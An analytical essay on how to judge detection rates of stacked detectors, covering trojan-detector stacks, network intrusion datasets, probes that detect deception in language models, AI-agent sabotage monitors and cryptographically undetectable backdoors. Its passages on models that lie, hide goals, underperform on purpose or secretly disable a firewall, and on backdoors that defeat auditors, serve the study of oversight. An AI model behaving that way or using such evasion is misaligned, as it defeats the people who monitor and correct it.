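The holdout results are therefore the ones that matter. On the holdout data, the LASSO stack had a lower loss than the best single detector in five of the nine rounds (1, 3, 4, 5 and 7), and the SVM stack did in all of those except round 1. In the other four rounds, both stacks did worse than the best single detector.

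This comparison slightly favours the single detectors because it uses the one that did best on the holdout set, which nobody could have known in advance. In practice, a user would have picked the detector with the lowest loss on the test set. In round 1 that detector had a holdout loss of 0.281, so both stacks would have beaten it. The number of rounds won by a stack would still be five.

According to the report's discussion, both stacks beat the single detectors on holdout data in rounds 5, 6 and 7, but in its table, two single detectors beat both stacks in round 6.

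### How much the losses changed

Reese and colleagues measured robustness by the percentage change in each loss between the test and holdout sets, ignoring direction. The average change was 13.83% for the single detectors that had done best on the test set, 51.17% for LASSO and 59.90% for the SVM stack. They conclude that single detectors are currently the more reliable choice.

This measure counts improvements as instability. For example, LASSO's loss fell in rounds 1, 5 and 7, and each fall raised its average change. But this hardly affects the comparison here, since averaging the signed changes gives increases of about 11%, 45% and 60%.

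A bigger problem is that a stack's loss starts artificially low on the models it learned from, so some increase on new models is inevitable. In round 5 the SVM stack's loss rose by 106%, from 0.087 to 0.179, but it was still well below the best single detector's loss of 0.241. The stack was the better choice in that round, even though by this measure it was one of the least robust results in the study.

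Reese and colleagues suspect that the stacks overfitted. That is plausible for the SVM stack, whose loss rose in every round. Overfitting explains less well why LASSO's loss doubled in round 6. LASSO's meta-learner had at most seven detector weights to fit, and the test set had 480 models, so there was little room for overfitting.

A few very confident errors may have caused most of the increase in average cross-entropy from 0.166 to 0.343. A linear regression can give outputs below 0 or above 1, which have to be capped before calculating cross-entropy. The researchers kept the detectors' own confidences at least 10⁻¹² away from 0 and 1. If they treated the stack's outputs the same way, one error at the cap would contribute 27.6 to the total, and three among 480 models would raise the average by 0.17. This is only a guess, but the second study supports the view that the meta-learner was at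 fault and the detectors' scores were informative.

### The random-forest study

The second study used a random forest as the meta-learner. A random forest averages many decision trees, each fitted to a random resample of the data, so its output always stays between 0 and 1. The researchers built forests for rounds 3 and 6 from the same 17 and 7 detectors as in the first study. They also looked for smaller sets of detectors that would do nearly as well. In round 3 they proceeded as follows:

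1. Calculate Kendall's tau between every pair of detectors, and treat 1 − tau as the distance between them. Rank correlation makes sense here because a decision tree uses only the order of a detector's scores.
2. Group nearby detectors into clusters, and take the detector with the lowest test loss from each cluster.
3. Increase the number of clusters until accuracy stops improving. This gave seven detectors.
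4. Remove the detectors with low permutation importance, one at a time. This left four.
5. Try adding two detectors from a team that the clustering had underrepresented, and keep those that contribute enough. This gave a final set of five.

Step 5 was necessary because that team's detectors gave only two or three different scores, which made them look closer together than they were. When the forest had all 17 detectors, none of them had high permutation importance, presumably because when the researchers shuffled one detector's scores, the forest could still use its near-duplicates.

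These are the losses on the holdout models, with the number of detectors in brackets:

| Detectors in the forest | Round 3 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.148 (17) | 0.203 (7) |
| Selected set | 0.149 (5) | 0.218 (4) |
| Team A only | 0.295 (5) | none qualified |
| Team B only | 0.233 (9) | 0.280 (4) |
| Team C only | 0.380 (3) | 0.329 (3) |

In round 3, five detectors did practically as well as 17. The researchers repeated the comparison on 1,000 random subsamples and estimated that the five-detector forest was worse by between 0.0004 and 0.0014 on average. That interval is narrow partly because they drew so many subsamples from the same fixed set of models, so it is weak evidence of how the two forests would compare on new models.

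Combining detectors from different teams clearly helped, and the larger number of detectors can't explain the improvement. Five detectors from three teams had a loss of 0.149, while nine from Team B had a loss of 0.233. In round 6, two detectors from each of two teams did better than all four from Team B. The teams must have made partly different errors, or had useful information about different models. This is the best evidence in either study that some of the detectors' agreement was informative.

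The round 6 result also changes how to interpret the first study. With the same seven detectors, the forest had a holdout loss of 0.203, compared with 0.343 for LASSO, 0.337 for the SVM stack and 0.296 for the best single detector. So the detectors' scores contained enough information to beat the best detector, but LASSO and the SVM stack failed to use it. Two rounds are too few to show that random forests would have done best in all nine.

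### What the detectors' correlations mean

In each round, the average correlation between two detectors' confidences was between 0.68 and 0.87. Reese and colleagues suggest that highly correlated detectors make similar errors, which a stack may amplify. But they correlated confidences rather than errors, and accurate detectors should have correlated confidences.

We can roughly estimate how much of the correlation comes from accuracy. A detector that is right 91% of the time, and always gives its answer a probability of 91%, has a cross-entropy loss of 0.30, which is about the loss of the best single detector in round 3. If two such detectors made independent errors, their confidences would have a correlation of 0.67. For the weakest detectors in that round's stack, with losses of about 0.43, the same calculation gives 0.48.

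The actual average correlation in round 3 was 0.74 on the test models. The detectors therefore probably shared some errors, but being right about the same models could explain most of the correlation. This is only an approximation, because real detectors vary their confidence from case to case. The most similar pairs had a correlation of 0.99, so they must have made nearly all their errors together.

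The correlations also don't predict where stacking worked. Round 6 had the lowest average correlation on the holdout models, 0.68, yet both stacks did worse than the best single detector. In round 7 the average was 0.84, and both stacks did much better than the best single detector.

### What the detectors had learned

These losses don't show what the detectors had learned to recognise. Both studies treated each detector as a column of numbers. The test and holdout models in each round came from the same collection, so a stack could do well on both by relying on a quirk of how the organisers made that round's models.

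In other analyses in the report, the organisers ran detectors from rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the models from all three rounds, all of which classified traffic signs. The leading team's round 2 detectors did well on round 2, generalised slightly to round 3, and did poorly on round 4. That team's later detectors generalised better, but another team's round 3 detectors did poorly on both of the other rounds. Some detectors had evidently learned something specific to one round. The researchers didn't run the stacks on other rounds, so we don't know whether combining detectors would have improved generalisation.

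In another analysis, researchers fitted a decision tree to each detector to predict from a model's properties whether the detector would judge that model correctly. This shows where a detector works, but not what it looks for. Coverage was also thin, since in one round the researchers had about 300 models for about 900 million possible combinations of properties.

The most direct evidence of shared error is that 36 of the 252 clean models in round 5 (14%) were misjudged by at least half of the teams, counting only each team's best detector. For comparison, if five teams each wrongly flagged 10% of clean models and their errors were independent, three or more teams would wrongly flag the same model in only about 1% of cases.

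Half of those 36 models were trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, although eleven datasets were in use. Reese and colleagues offer two explanations. The dataset may have given the models real weaknesses that resemble trojans, or it may have differed so much from the others that the detectors didn't work on models trained on it. Under either explanation, most of the teams agreed on a trojan that nobody had planted. Reese and colleagues checked many properties of the models, so some of the patterns they found may be due to chance.

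The stacks nevertheless did very well in round 5, where LASSO's holdout loss of 0.152 was the lowest of any stack in the first study. A majority vote of the teams would have failed on many of those 36 models, so the meta-learner had probably learned to discount the detectors that raised false alarms on them. It could learn this because its training data included such models, correctly labelled as clean. If most of the detectors misclassified some new kind of model in the same way, the weights that worked in round 5 would not protect the stack.

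## What an aggregate detection rate measures

Suppose the network monitor flags all 300 attacks in a test set. Its detection rate is 100%, but a monitor that misses one attack in 200 on average would also flag all 300 about 22% of the time. The test shows only that the monitor probably doesn't miss often.

### What a perfect score proves

Let q be the true miss rate. If the cases are independent, the probability of no misses in n cases is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of q at which this probability falls to 5%:

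q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation 3/n is good for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With 300 attacks and no misses, the bound is 1%. To show that the miss rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 attacks without a miss. A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

With only three attacks, as in the Heartbleed test set that Jacobs and colleagues used for their random forest, the bound is 63%, and it applies only to attacks from the same source as the test cases. The forest missed all of their new Heartbleed attacks, which behaved differently from those in the test set.

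The bound also assumes that cases are independent, which is rarely true of network data. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) counts both the flows and the attack campaigns in several public datasets. CIC-IDS-2017 has 251,723 denial-of-service flows, but they come from only five campaigns, each run with a different tool. A detector that misses one flow in a campaign will probably miss many others in it, because the tool produces similar flows.

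The formula for effective votes works here too. With k flows per campaign and a correlation of ρ between misses in the same campaign, n flows are worth about

n / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. If a detector caught all 251,723 flows and the campaigns were equally large, the bounds would be:

| Correlation between misses in a campaign | Effective number of cases | Upper bound on the miss rate |
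|---|---|---|
| 0 | 251,723 | 0.001% |
| 0.01 | 499 | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 50 | 5.8% |
| 1 | 5 | 45% |

Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the bound about 500 times weaker. If a detector misses nothing, the auditor also has no data for estimating the correlation, so it is safest to count campaigns. The same dataset has 1,956 flows from bots (infected machines under remote control), all from one campaign. A detector could catch every one of these flows and still miss most future bot campaigns.

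### When most alarms are false

A detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate can still raise mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose one connection in a thousand is an attack. Among 100,000 connections, the detector flags 99 of the 100 attacks and 999 of the 99,900 harmless connections. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or 9%, are real.

In general, if π is the share of cases that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

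precision = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

Catching every attack would raise the precision in this example from 9.0% to only 9.1%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 50%. When attacks are rare, the false-positive rate matters far more than the detection rate to the people who have to investigate the alarms.

Attacks usually make up a much larger share of test sets than of real traffic. About a fifth of the flows in CIC-IDS-2017 are attacks, and with that mix the same detector would have a precision of 96%. The F1 score also depends on the mix, because it includes precision. It would be 0.99 on a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless connections, and 0.17 with one attack in a thousand connections. Precision and F1 from a test set therefore don't apply to a network where attacks are rarer, but anyone who has d and f can recalculate them for that network.

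### A majority vote that missed rare attacks

An average over all cases mostly reflects the common ones. In *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*, Wang (2026) compared several ways of combining classifiers that name the type of attack, using 100,000 flows from CIC-IDS-2017 and ten random seeds. Wang's standard set-up has five classifiers: three kinds of boosted trees, a random forest and a neural network.

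The best single model, the random forest, had an accuracy of 99.5%, and so did a majority vote. But the random forest's average recall on rare attacks (bots, password guessing and attacks on websites) was 75.2%, while the vote's was 58.9%.

A classifier can miss the rarest attacks with almost no loss of accuracy. By Campos's counts, bots and website attacks together make up 0.15% of the flows, so missing all of them would lower accuracy by only 0.15 percentage points.

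Wang suggests that weighted averaging diluted the signal from a strong classifier. Wang doesn't test this explanation for the majority vote, but a vote can fail in a similar way. Suppose one classifier recognises 75% of some rare attack, the other four recognise 30% each, and their errors are independent. At least three of the five then recognise the attack only 28% of the time. If all five instead recognise 99% of a common attack, the vote almost never misses it. Condorcet's theorem requires voters who are right more than half the time, and the same classifiers can meet that condition for common attacks but not for rare ones.

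Two other combination rules were also about 99.5% accurate. The rule that weights each classifier by its contribution to the group detected 99.7% of distributed denial-of-service flows, 26.5% of website attacks and 4.3% of bots. The rule that weights each classifier by its own accuracy detected 42.8% of website attacks and 10.9% of bots.

The exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain. A random sample of 100,000 flows would contain only 70 or 80 flows from each of the two rarest types, and recall on website attacks had a standard deviation of more than 30 points across seeds. Also, the recalls for individual attacks average 42% and 50% for these two rules, but Wang reports 56% and 68% for rare attacks as a group.

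This experiment had no trained meta-learner. A meta-learner could in principle learn to give more weight to the random forest's predictions about bots, though it would have only a few dozen examples to learn from. Wang did test stacks on another intrusion dataset, UNSW-NB15, where the task was only to separate attacks from harmless traffic. Two stacks each had an F1 score of 0.951, compared with 0.942 for the best single model. But the stacks missed 4.9% and 5.5% of the attacks, while the single model missed 3.7%. Their F1 was higher because they raised fewer false alarms, which may or may not be worth the extra misses.

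Wang's main subject is calibration. A detector is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the cases to which it gives a 30% probability of attack are attacks. Wang argues that calibrated models with correlated outputs can produce a badly calibrated average. In a simulation of five such models, the miss rate rose from 2.8% to 20.3%. The simulation assumes that each model adjusts its output for the information the others probably have, and that the true probability is the average of the models' unadjusted estimates. Neither assumption necessarily holds for ordinary classifiers.

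On three real datasets, the classifiers' outputs had correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, much higher than the 0.5 in the simulation, but the stacks' average calibration error was still at most 2 percentage points. Because calibration error is an average, it can hide failures on rare attacks, as accuracy can. On CIC-IDS-2017, it was 0.3 points for the random forest and 0.6 for the vote, a much smaller difference than the gap in their rare-attack recall.

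Giving each class equal weight when averaging recall makes such failures easier to see. Campos trained a random forest to sort the flows in UNSW-NB15 into ten classes. Its average recall was 80.5% when classes were weighted by size but 38.2% when they were weighted equally, because it consistently classified only harmless traffic and one common type of attack correctly.

### Holding out whole campaigns

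Campos also reproduced the near-perfect scores that researchers often report on CIC-IDS-2017. A random forest and a single decision tree, trained on a random 70% of the flows and tested on the other 30%, both had an F1 score of 0.997 at separating attacks from harmless traffic.

Such a split leaks information from the training data to the test. If a campaign consists of 1,000 similar flows, about 700 go into training and 300 into the test set. A classifier can recognise the 300 by their resemblance to the 700 without learning anything that would help it detect the next campaign. Campos therefore tested on one campaign at a time, after training on all the others. Where the data didn't identify campaigns, Campos used days instead.

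These are the results for the model with the highest F1 in each test:

| Test | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split, CIC-IDS-2017 | Random forest | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Held-out campaigns, CIC-IDS-2017 | Boosted trees | 0.801 | 0.474 | 0.596 |
| Held-out campaigns, corrected dataset | Boosted trees | 0.989 | 0.912 | 0.949 |
| Trained on the 2017 data, tested on 2018 data | Random forest | 0.897 | 0.683 | 0.776 |
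| Trained on the 2018 data, tested on 2017 data | Random forest | 0.538 | 0.401 | 0.459 |

Leakage doesn't explain the whole fall from 0.997 to 0.596. The model and some of the data preparation also changed, though the best random forest in the stricter test scored even lower, at 0.519. The stricter test was also harder because each denial-of-service campaign used its own tool, so holding out a campaign meant testing the classifier on a tool it had never seen.

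The corrected dataset suggests that errors in the data caused much of the fall. Other researchers had reprocessed the original recordings to fix wrong labels and badly separated flows, and Campos kept only the attacks that succeeded. On this version, the F1 score with held-out campaigns was 0.949. The two versions also differ in their features and number of flows, so the improvement isn't purely the effect of better labels. Still, the result shows that a low score under a strict test can come from faults in the test data as well as in the detector. A random split would tend to hide such faults, because a mistake that affects a whole campaign appears in both training and test data, and a classifier gets credit for reproducing it.

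The transfer tests used a dataset that the same project produced in 2018, with largely the same attack tools but a different network. The random forest trained on the 2017 data detected 68.3% of the 2018 attacks. The boosted trees, which had done best on held-out campaigns, detected only 23.5%.

The mix of classes accounts for much of the difference between the random forest's F1 of 0.776 in this test and the 0.596 for held-out campaigns. Campos had discarded most of the harmless 2018 flows, leaving about 2 million of 13.5 million, so attacks outnumbered harmless traffic. The published figures imply that the random forest's false-positive rate was about 11%. If that rate held for all 13.5 million harmless flows, its precision would fall from 90% to 56% and its F1 to about 0.62.

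Leakage is a particular danger for a stack because it can distort both the out-of-fold predictions that train the meta-learner and the final test. This happens when a developer assigns individual flows to folds at random. To prevent it, the developer has to keep each campaign within a single fold and exclude the final test's campaigns from the training of both the base classifiers and the meta-learner.

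Vela and Pellicer (2026), in *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found a leak through timestamps, much like the one in the IoT data that Roy and Minu studied. Each type of attack in their dataset came from a separate recording session. When they removed the date and time of day, the average F1 across classes fell from 0.984 to 0.662.

### Inputs that are missing in use

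Vela and Pellicer were building a system for criminal and disciplinary investigations, where the evidence is whatever an organisation happened to record. Their reference model, a set of boosted trees that used 78 measurements of each flow, had an F1 score of 0.9992 on CIC-IDS-2017.

They then gave it a real alert from Suricata, a common intrusion detector, about someone guessing passwords for remote logins. The alert supplied only 4 of the 78 measurements. The software set the others to zero, and the model classified the attack as normal traffic. A model with only five inputs, all of which the evidence could usually supply, gave the same alert a 74% probability of being malicious, although its F1 was lower, at 0.9655.

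One alert can't show which model is better overall, but it does show that 0.9992 was an estimate for flows with complete measurements, which the system's users wouldn't have. An auditor can check for this problem without new attacks by setting the same 74 inputs to zero throughout the test set and measuring the detection rate again.

In a stack, a missing input can disable several components at once. Suppose the invented network monitor loses its clock, and A and B then give every connection a score of 0. The meta-learner's formula becomes z = −4 + 2c. Since c is at most 1, z can't rise above −2, so the stack will never flag anything. A detection rate measured on complete data would not reflect this failure.

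Vela and Pellicer found a second failure when they ran the system on 111 events recorded from their own computer. It classified all 111 as malicious, although they had checked the traffic by hand and found it legitimate. They traced this to three faults. One was that the system counted events without allowing for the length of the recording. Another was that the training software ignored the attack types in the data, so the models learned only to separate attacks from normal traffic.

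A model with this last fault had an F1 of 0.9932. After it was retrained on the same data to distinguish 18 categories, its F1 was 0.6214. The score fell because the earlier figure measured an easier task than the one the system was supposed to perform. After the corrections, the system classified about 87% of the events in the recording as normal.

### One average for many kinds of deception

Similar problems arise with detectors that monitor language models. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a large set of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that takes these activations as input. Researchers hope to use probes to detect when a model is being deceptive, even when its text looks innocent.

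In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small language model from Google. They gave the model simple factual statements under two instructions, one to be honest and one to be deceptive, and trained each probe to tell from the activations which instruction the model had been given. Some pairs of instructions were general, while others targeted one of 16 kinds of deception, such as concealment, bluffing or lying under pressure. They then tested the probes on ten datasets of honest and deceptive answers.

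A standard probe from earlier work had an average AUC of 0.689. The best general-purpose probe, chosen using 50 examples from each of three datasets, averaged 0.721, a gain of 0.032. Choosing the best of the 16 specialised probes for each dataset after seeing the results gave an average of 0.797, a gain of 0.108 over the standard probe.

The 0.108 is optimistic because the best of 16 results, chosen after the fact, partly reflects luck. To check how much was luck, Natarajan and colleagues took the probe that ranked first on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. It ranked first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6% by chance. They also generated test data for each of the 16 kinds of deception. The probe designed for a given kind beat the standard probe for 12 of them, but ranked among the top three probes for only 8. Matching probes to kinds of deception seems to help, but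 a user who has to choose in advance would probably gain less than 0.108.

The averages also cover a wide range of results. The standard probe's AUC was 0.984 on a dataset where the model was told to lie, and 0.374 on one where it was under pressure to contradict facts it knew. An AUC below 0.5 means that honest answers tended to get higher deception scores than lies. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset had an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the activations contained the information needed to tell lies from honest answers. But a probe trained on one kind of deception often failed to detect another.

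Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, got even more uneven results with a different language model, Mistral Small 3.1. They trained probes at two layers, one a fifth of the way through the model and the other two thirds of the way. These are the results for logistic regression on four kinds of lie:

| What the model lies about | AUC, early layer | AUC, later layer | Recall, early layer | Recall, later layer |
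|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact about itself, as part of a game | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Answers to questions on hazardous subjects | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Whether it has hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The later layer was better than the early one for the first two kinds of lie and much worse for the third, but the average AUCs, 0.49 for the early layer and 0.46 for the later one, make both probes look useless and the choice of layer look unimportant. A probe with an AUC of 0.13 does have information, since reversing its scores would give 0.87. But reversing them for every kind of lie would ruin the probe on the first, so the user would need to know which kind to expect.

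The recall figures can mislead too. At the later layer, the probe flagged 76% of the false answers on hazardous subjects. Since the AUC there was 0.31, it probably flagged an even larger share of the honest ones. Moustafa and colleagues leave false-positive rates to future work, so readers can learn little from the 76% about how useful the probe would be.

In Natarajan and colleagues' experiments, the choice of layer explained only 2.7% of the variation in performance, while the wording of the instructions explained 70.6%. This needn't contradict the table, because they compared just three layers, and a layer that improves detection of some kinds of deception but worsens it for others can have little effect on an overall score.

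Both groups suggest combining specialised probes, and Moustafa and colleagues propose adding a model to choose which probe to rely on in each case. This would be a kind of stack, and it would work only as well as the added model could recognise the kind of deception. Campos found a comparable trade-off in detecting network attacks. A detector trained only for distributed denial-of-service attacks raised recall on them from 0.2% to 68.4%, but half of its alarms were false.

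### Larger probes and fixed false-positive rates

More training data can make a general probe better. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, assembled 163,016 transcripts with many forms of falsehood and used them to train four designs of probe. Two are simple ensembles that fit a separate probe at each of six layers and average the scores. The other two use the six layers jointly. All four got better at detecting sabotage by AI agents as the number of transcripts grew. Drawing the same number of transcripts from more kinds of source helped little.

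All the layers in the ensembles passed a check on their training loss, so the average weighted them equally. An ensemble's AUC doesn't show which layers its performance came from, or whether those layers differ between kinds of lie.

Results still varied with the kind of deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a probe that reads the layers jointly on eight language models, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of them, 0.83 and 0.81 for two, and 0.63 for the last, which was meant to underperform at mathematics. The researchers argue that this model may not have believed it had the goal. After they showed it an example of the hidden behaviour, the AUC rose to 0.93.

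The probe's detection rate could differ greatly between settings even for a single model. The model with the AUC of 0.997 had learned to promote a fictional company to paying customers only. The probe caught 94% of its denials of this goal to paying customers, at a false-positive rate of 2%, but only 2% of its denials to other users. The model may have had no goal to hide when talking to other users, so the denials the probe didn't catch there needn't count as misses. But someone who tested the model only as a non-paying user would have found little sign of the goal.

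Two detectors with nearly the same AUC can differ widely in how much they catch at a low false-positive rate. In one test from the same research, AI agents carried out tasks on a computer, and some also had instructions to secretly do something harmful, such as disabling a firewall. On the same steps of one agent's work, a probe had an AUC of 0.980 and a language model that read the transcript had 0.976. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the probe flagged 73% of the steps after the secret task began, and the language model flagged 35%. The AUC covers every possible threshold, including many that produce far too many false alarms for practical use.

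The 1% false-positive rate is per step. Honest runs by this agent averaged 78 steps, so if false alarms were independent, about 54% of runs of that length would contain at least one. False alarms probably cluster in certain runs, which would lower that figure. A monitor has to flag only one step to draw attention to a harmful run, so it could catch well over 73% of harmful runs. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the same steps they used to report results, so the false-positive rate on new work could differ.

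### Figures to report beside the average

Campos recommends reporting recall for each class, averages that give classes equal weight, and either the mix of classes or the number of campaigns. A report on a stack should add a few more. For the detector from the start, which flagged 18 of 20 attacks and 49 of 980 harmless connections, the figures might look like this, with the details about campaigns and attack types invented:

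| Figure | Example |
|---|---|
| Cases, misses and independent campaigns | 20 attacks from 4 campaigns, 2 missed |
| Detection rate and false-positive rate at the threshold in use | 90% and 5% |
| Expected precision where the stack will run | 1.8%, if one connection in 1,000 is an attack |
| Recall for each kind of attack, with counts | 12 of 12 floods, 6 of 8 password-guessing attempts |
| The same figures for the best single component | 11 of 12 floods, 8 of 8 password-guessing attempts |
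| How the developer divided the data | Whole campaigns held out from both levels of the stack |
| Results on data from another source | 11 of 20 attacks on a second network |
| Results with inputs missing | 9 of 20 attacks when the timestamp is blank |

Comparing a stacked ensemble with its best component requires data that was not used to fit the meta-learner or choose that component. For instance, the TrojAI stacks beat the best single detector less often on the holdout models than on the test models.

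Breaking results down into groups makes each group's detection rate less certain, because each group contains fewer cases. If the attacks were independent, detecting 18 of 20 would give a 95% interval for the detection rate of 68% to 99%, and detecting 6 of 8 would give 35% to 97%. With dozens of groups, a few will look bad by chance, so a developer should choose the groups before seeing the results and collect more cases of any attack that would do serious harm if missed.

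## Whether a high detection rate certifies sound internal behaviour

Certifying a stack means giving other people good enough grounds to rely on it without examining it themselves. A certificate needs a definite claim and the conditions under which the claim holds. Here the claim is that the stack's internal behaviour is sound, meaning that its decisions depend on features related to the label for reasons that will still hold where people use the stack. In the invented network monitor, it is sound to flag connections because they probe many ports, but not because of the afternoon on which they occurred, even if both reasons pick out the same connections.

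The case for treating a detection rate as a certificate goes like this:

1. The stack performs well on a fair test.
2. A stack would be unlikely to perform this well without a sound rule.
3. A sound rule keeps working in use.
4. So the test certifies the stack.

A careful developer can make the first premise true by using enough independent cases and preventing leakage between the training and test data. The other two premises are much weaker.

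### How strongly a good score favours a sound rule

The second premise is about probabilities, and Bayes' rule shows what it needs:

odds of soundness after the test = odds before × P(score this high | sound) / P(score this high | unsound)

Suppose a developer starts with even odds that a stack is sound, and a sound stack would detect at least 99% of attacks with probability 0.9. If an unsound stack would do so with probability 0.01, a detection rate of at least 99% raises the odds of soundness to 90 to 1. But if the data contain a shortcut that works throughout, an unsound stack might also reach that rate with probability 0.9, and the odds would stay even.

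A high detection rate can even be evidence that a stack is unsound. In Roy and Minu's intrusion data, boosted trees detected 36% of ARP spoofing flows from behaviour alone and 99.5% with timestamps. On data like these, a sound stack might have only a 0.1 probability of reaching 99%. A score of 99% would then lower the odds that the stack is sound to 1 to 9.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argue that unsound models often score as well as sound ones. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that perform about equally well on held-out data from the same source. Arbitrary details, such as the random seed, then determine which model the developer gets.

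One of their examples is a model of an epidemic. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average length of an infection. Early case counts reveal only this difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days and when β = 0.7 per day and D = 2 days. Both fit the early data perfectly, but the first predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts less than 5%.

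D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the best possible test score requires a shortcut. One skin-cancer classifier, for instance, relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks may have reflected information that the rest of the picture didn't contain, so a model that ignored them would have scored lower. Retraining such a model should reproduce the fault every time. When a procedure is underspecified, a sound model with an equally good score may exist, but nothing in the training leads the procedure to produce it.

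D'Amour and colleagues tested this on a system that predicts, every six hours, whether a hospital patient will develop acute kidney injury in the next 48 hours. The data came from the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained 15 neural networks, with five random seeds for each of three designs. All 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure that combines precision and recall across thresholds.

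The researchers then altered two features of the test records that reflect hospital routine more than the state of a patient's kidneys. They shifted the time of day, and they removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. Average performance fell by little more than a point, but many individual decisions changed. These are the changes for two networks that differed only in their random seed, when the researchers moved early-morning records to the afternoon and removed the extra blood tests:

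| Change in the decision | Network 1 | Network 2 | Same change in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| From "at risk" to "not at risk" | 1,400 | 1,206 | 423 |
| From "not at risk" to "at risk" | 394 | 764 | 103 |

The networks shared fewer than a third of their changes. The changes were few compared with the roughly 333,000 early-morning records that had the relevant blood test, so the average hardly moved. Some reliance on the time of day may be legitimate, since kidney function varies over the day. But the second network was far more sensitive to the alterations than the first, so they can't both have relied on hospital routine to the right extent.

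A good score didn't require the time of day either. A network that D'Amour and colleagues trained without it scored 36.8, slightly above all the others. This was a single preliminary run, and the network hadn't entirely lost the information. An extra output that the researchers attached to the network could identify the time of day with 85% accuracy from what the network had computed.

Combining models doesn't reliably solve the problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated ones, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Averaging all 50 classifiers did not beat the best single one on the pixelated photographs. A meta-learner fitted to ordinary photographs would have had little chance of identifying that classifier,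 because accuracy on ordinary photographs was at most weakly correlated with accuracy on pixelated ones.

### Two stacks that agree on every test case

The network monitor can be underspecified in the same way. Suppose every attack in the data happened on certain afternoons and all the harmless traffic came at other times. B, which reads only the timestamp, and C, which reads only behaviour, both give 0.9 to every attack and 0.1 to every harmless connection. One developer's meta-learner computes z = −4 + 8b, and another's computes z = −4 + 8c. Both meta-learners flag a connection when z is above 0.

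| Case | In the test? | b | c | z, timestamp stack | z, behaviour stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on an attack afternoon | yes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Harmless, at another time | yes | 0.1 | 0.1 | -3.2 | -3.2 |
| Attack at another time | no | 0.1 | 0.9 | -3.2 | 3.2 |
| Harmless, on an attack afternoon | no | 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.2 | -3.2 |

The two stacks give each test case the same score as each other, so they have the same detection rate, false-positive rate, AUC and cross-entropy loss. A larger test from the same source would tighten the statistical bounds on these figures but still not distinguish the stacks, even though one would catch every attack that came in the morning and the other would miss them all.

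A compromise between the two doesn't help much here. A meta-learner that computes z = −4 + 4b + 4c also gets every test case right, but it misses an attack at another time, because z is then exactly 0.

An auditor who thinks to edit the timestamp can tell the stacks apart with one edited case. D'Amour and colleagues recommend tests like this, designed around the needs of a particular application, but they also found that performance on one such test often correlates little with performance on another. A stack that passes the timestamp test may therefore still rely on something else, such as the time-to-live field.

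### Backdoors that efficient tests can't find

In these examples, the shortcut gets into the stack by accident. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a developer who plants a flaw deliberately. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The classifier does well on the bank's test data, but the company keeps a secret key. With this key, it can get any application approved by altering it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, and could sell these approvals.

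One of the two main results in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" applies to any classifier, whether a whole stack or a single component. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. Roughly, the company that trains the classifier adds a step that looks for a valid signature hidden in the input. If the step finds one, the classifier gives the answer the company wants, and otherwise it behaves as before. Finding an input on which the original and altered classifiers differ would amount to forging a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. This guarantee covers auditors who can only submit cases and see the outputs.

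The other result covers auditors who also have the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. It applies to two simple kinds of model: random Fourier features, and neural networks with a single hidden layer of random units. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data, but the random numbers it draws at the start contain a hidden pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone who could efficiently tell these numbers from honestly drawn ones could solve a problem that researchers believe is intractable. That problem comes from the mathematics of lattices for the Fourier models, and for the neural networks it is finding a planted clique, a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph.

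For a backdoor that is undetectable in this sense, any efficient detector's detection rate is practically equal to its false-positive rate. This includes a stack of trojan detectors, however well it did on the trojans that the TrojAI organisers planted.

These theorems rest on standard but unproven assumptions about what computers can't do efficiently. The second hasn't been shown to cover boosted trees or deep networks, and neither is evidence that honest developers produce such backdoors by accident. But if an outside company trained the stack, the bank would see a high detection rate on ordinary cases whether or not the stack had a backdoor.

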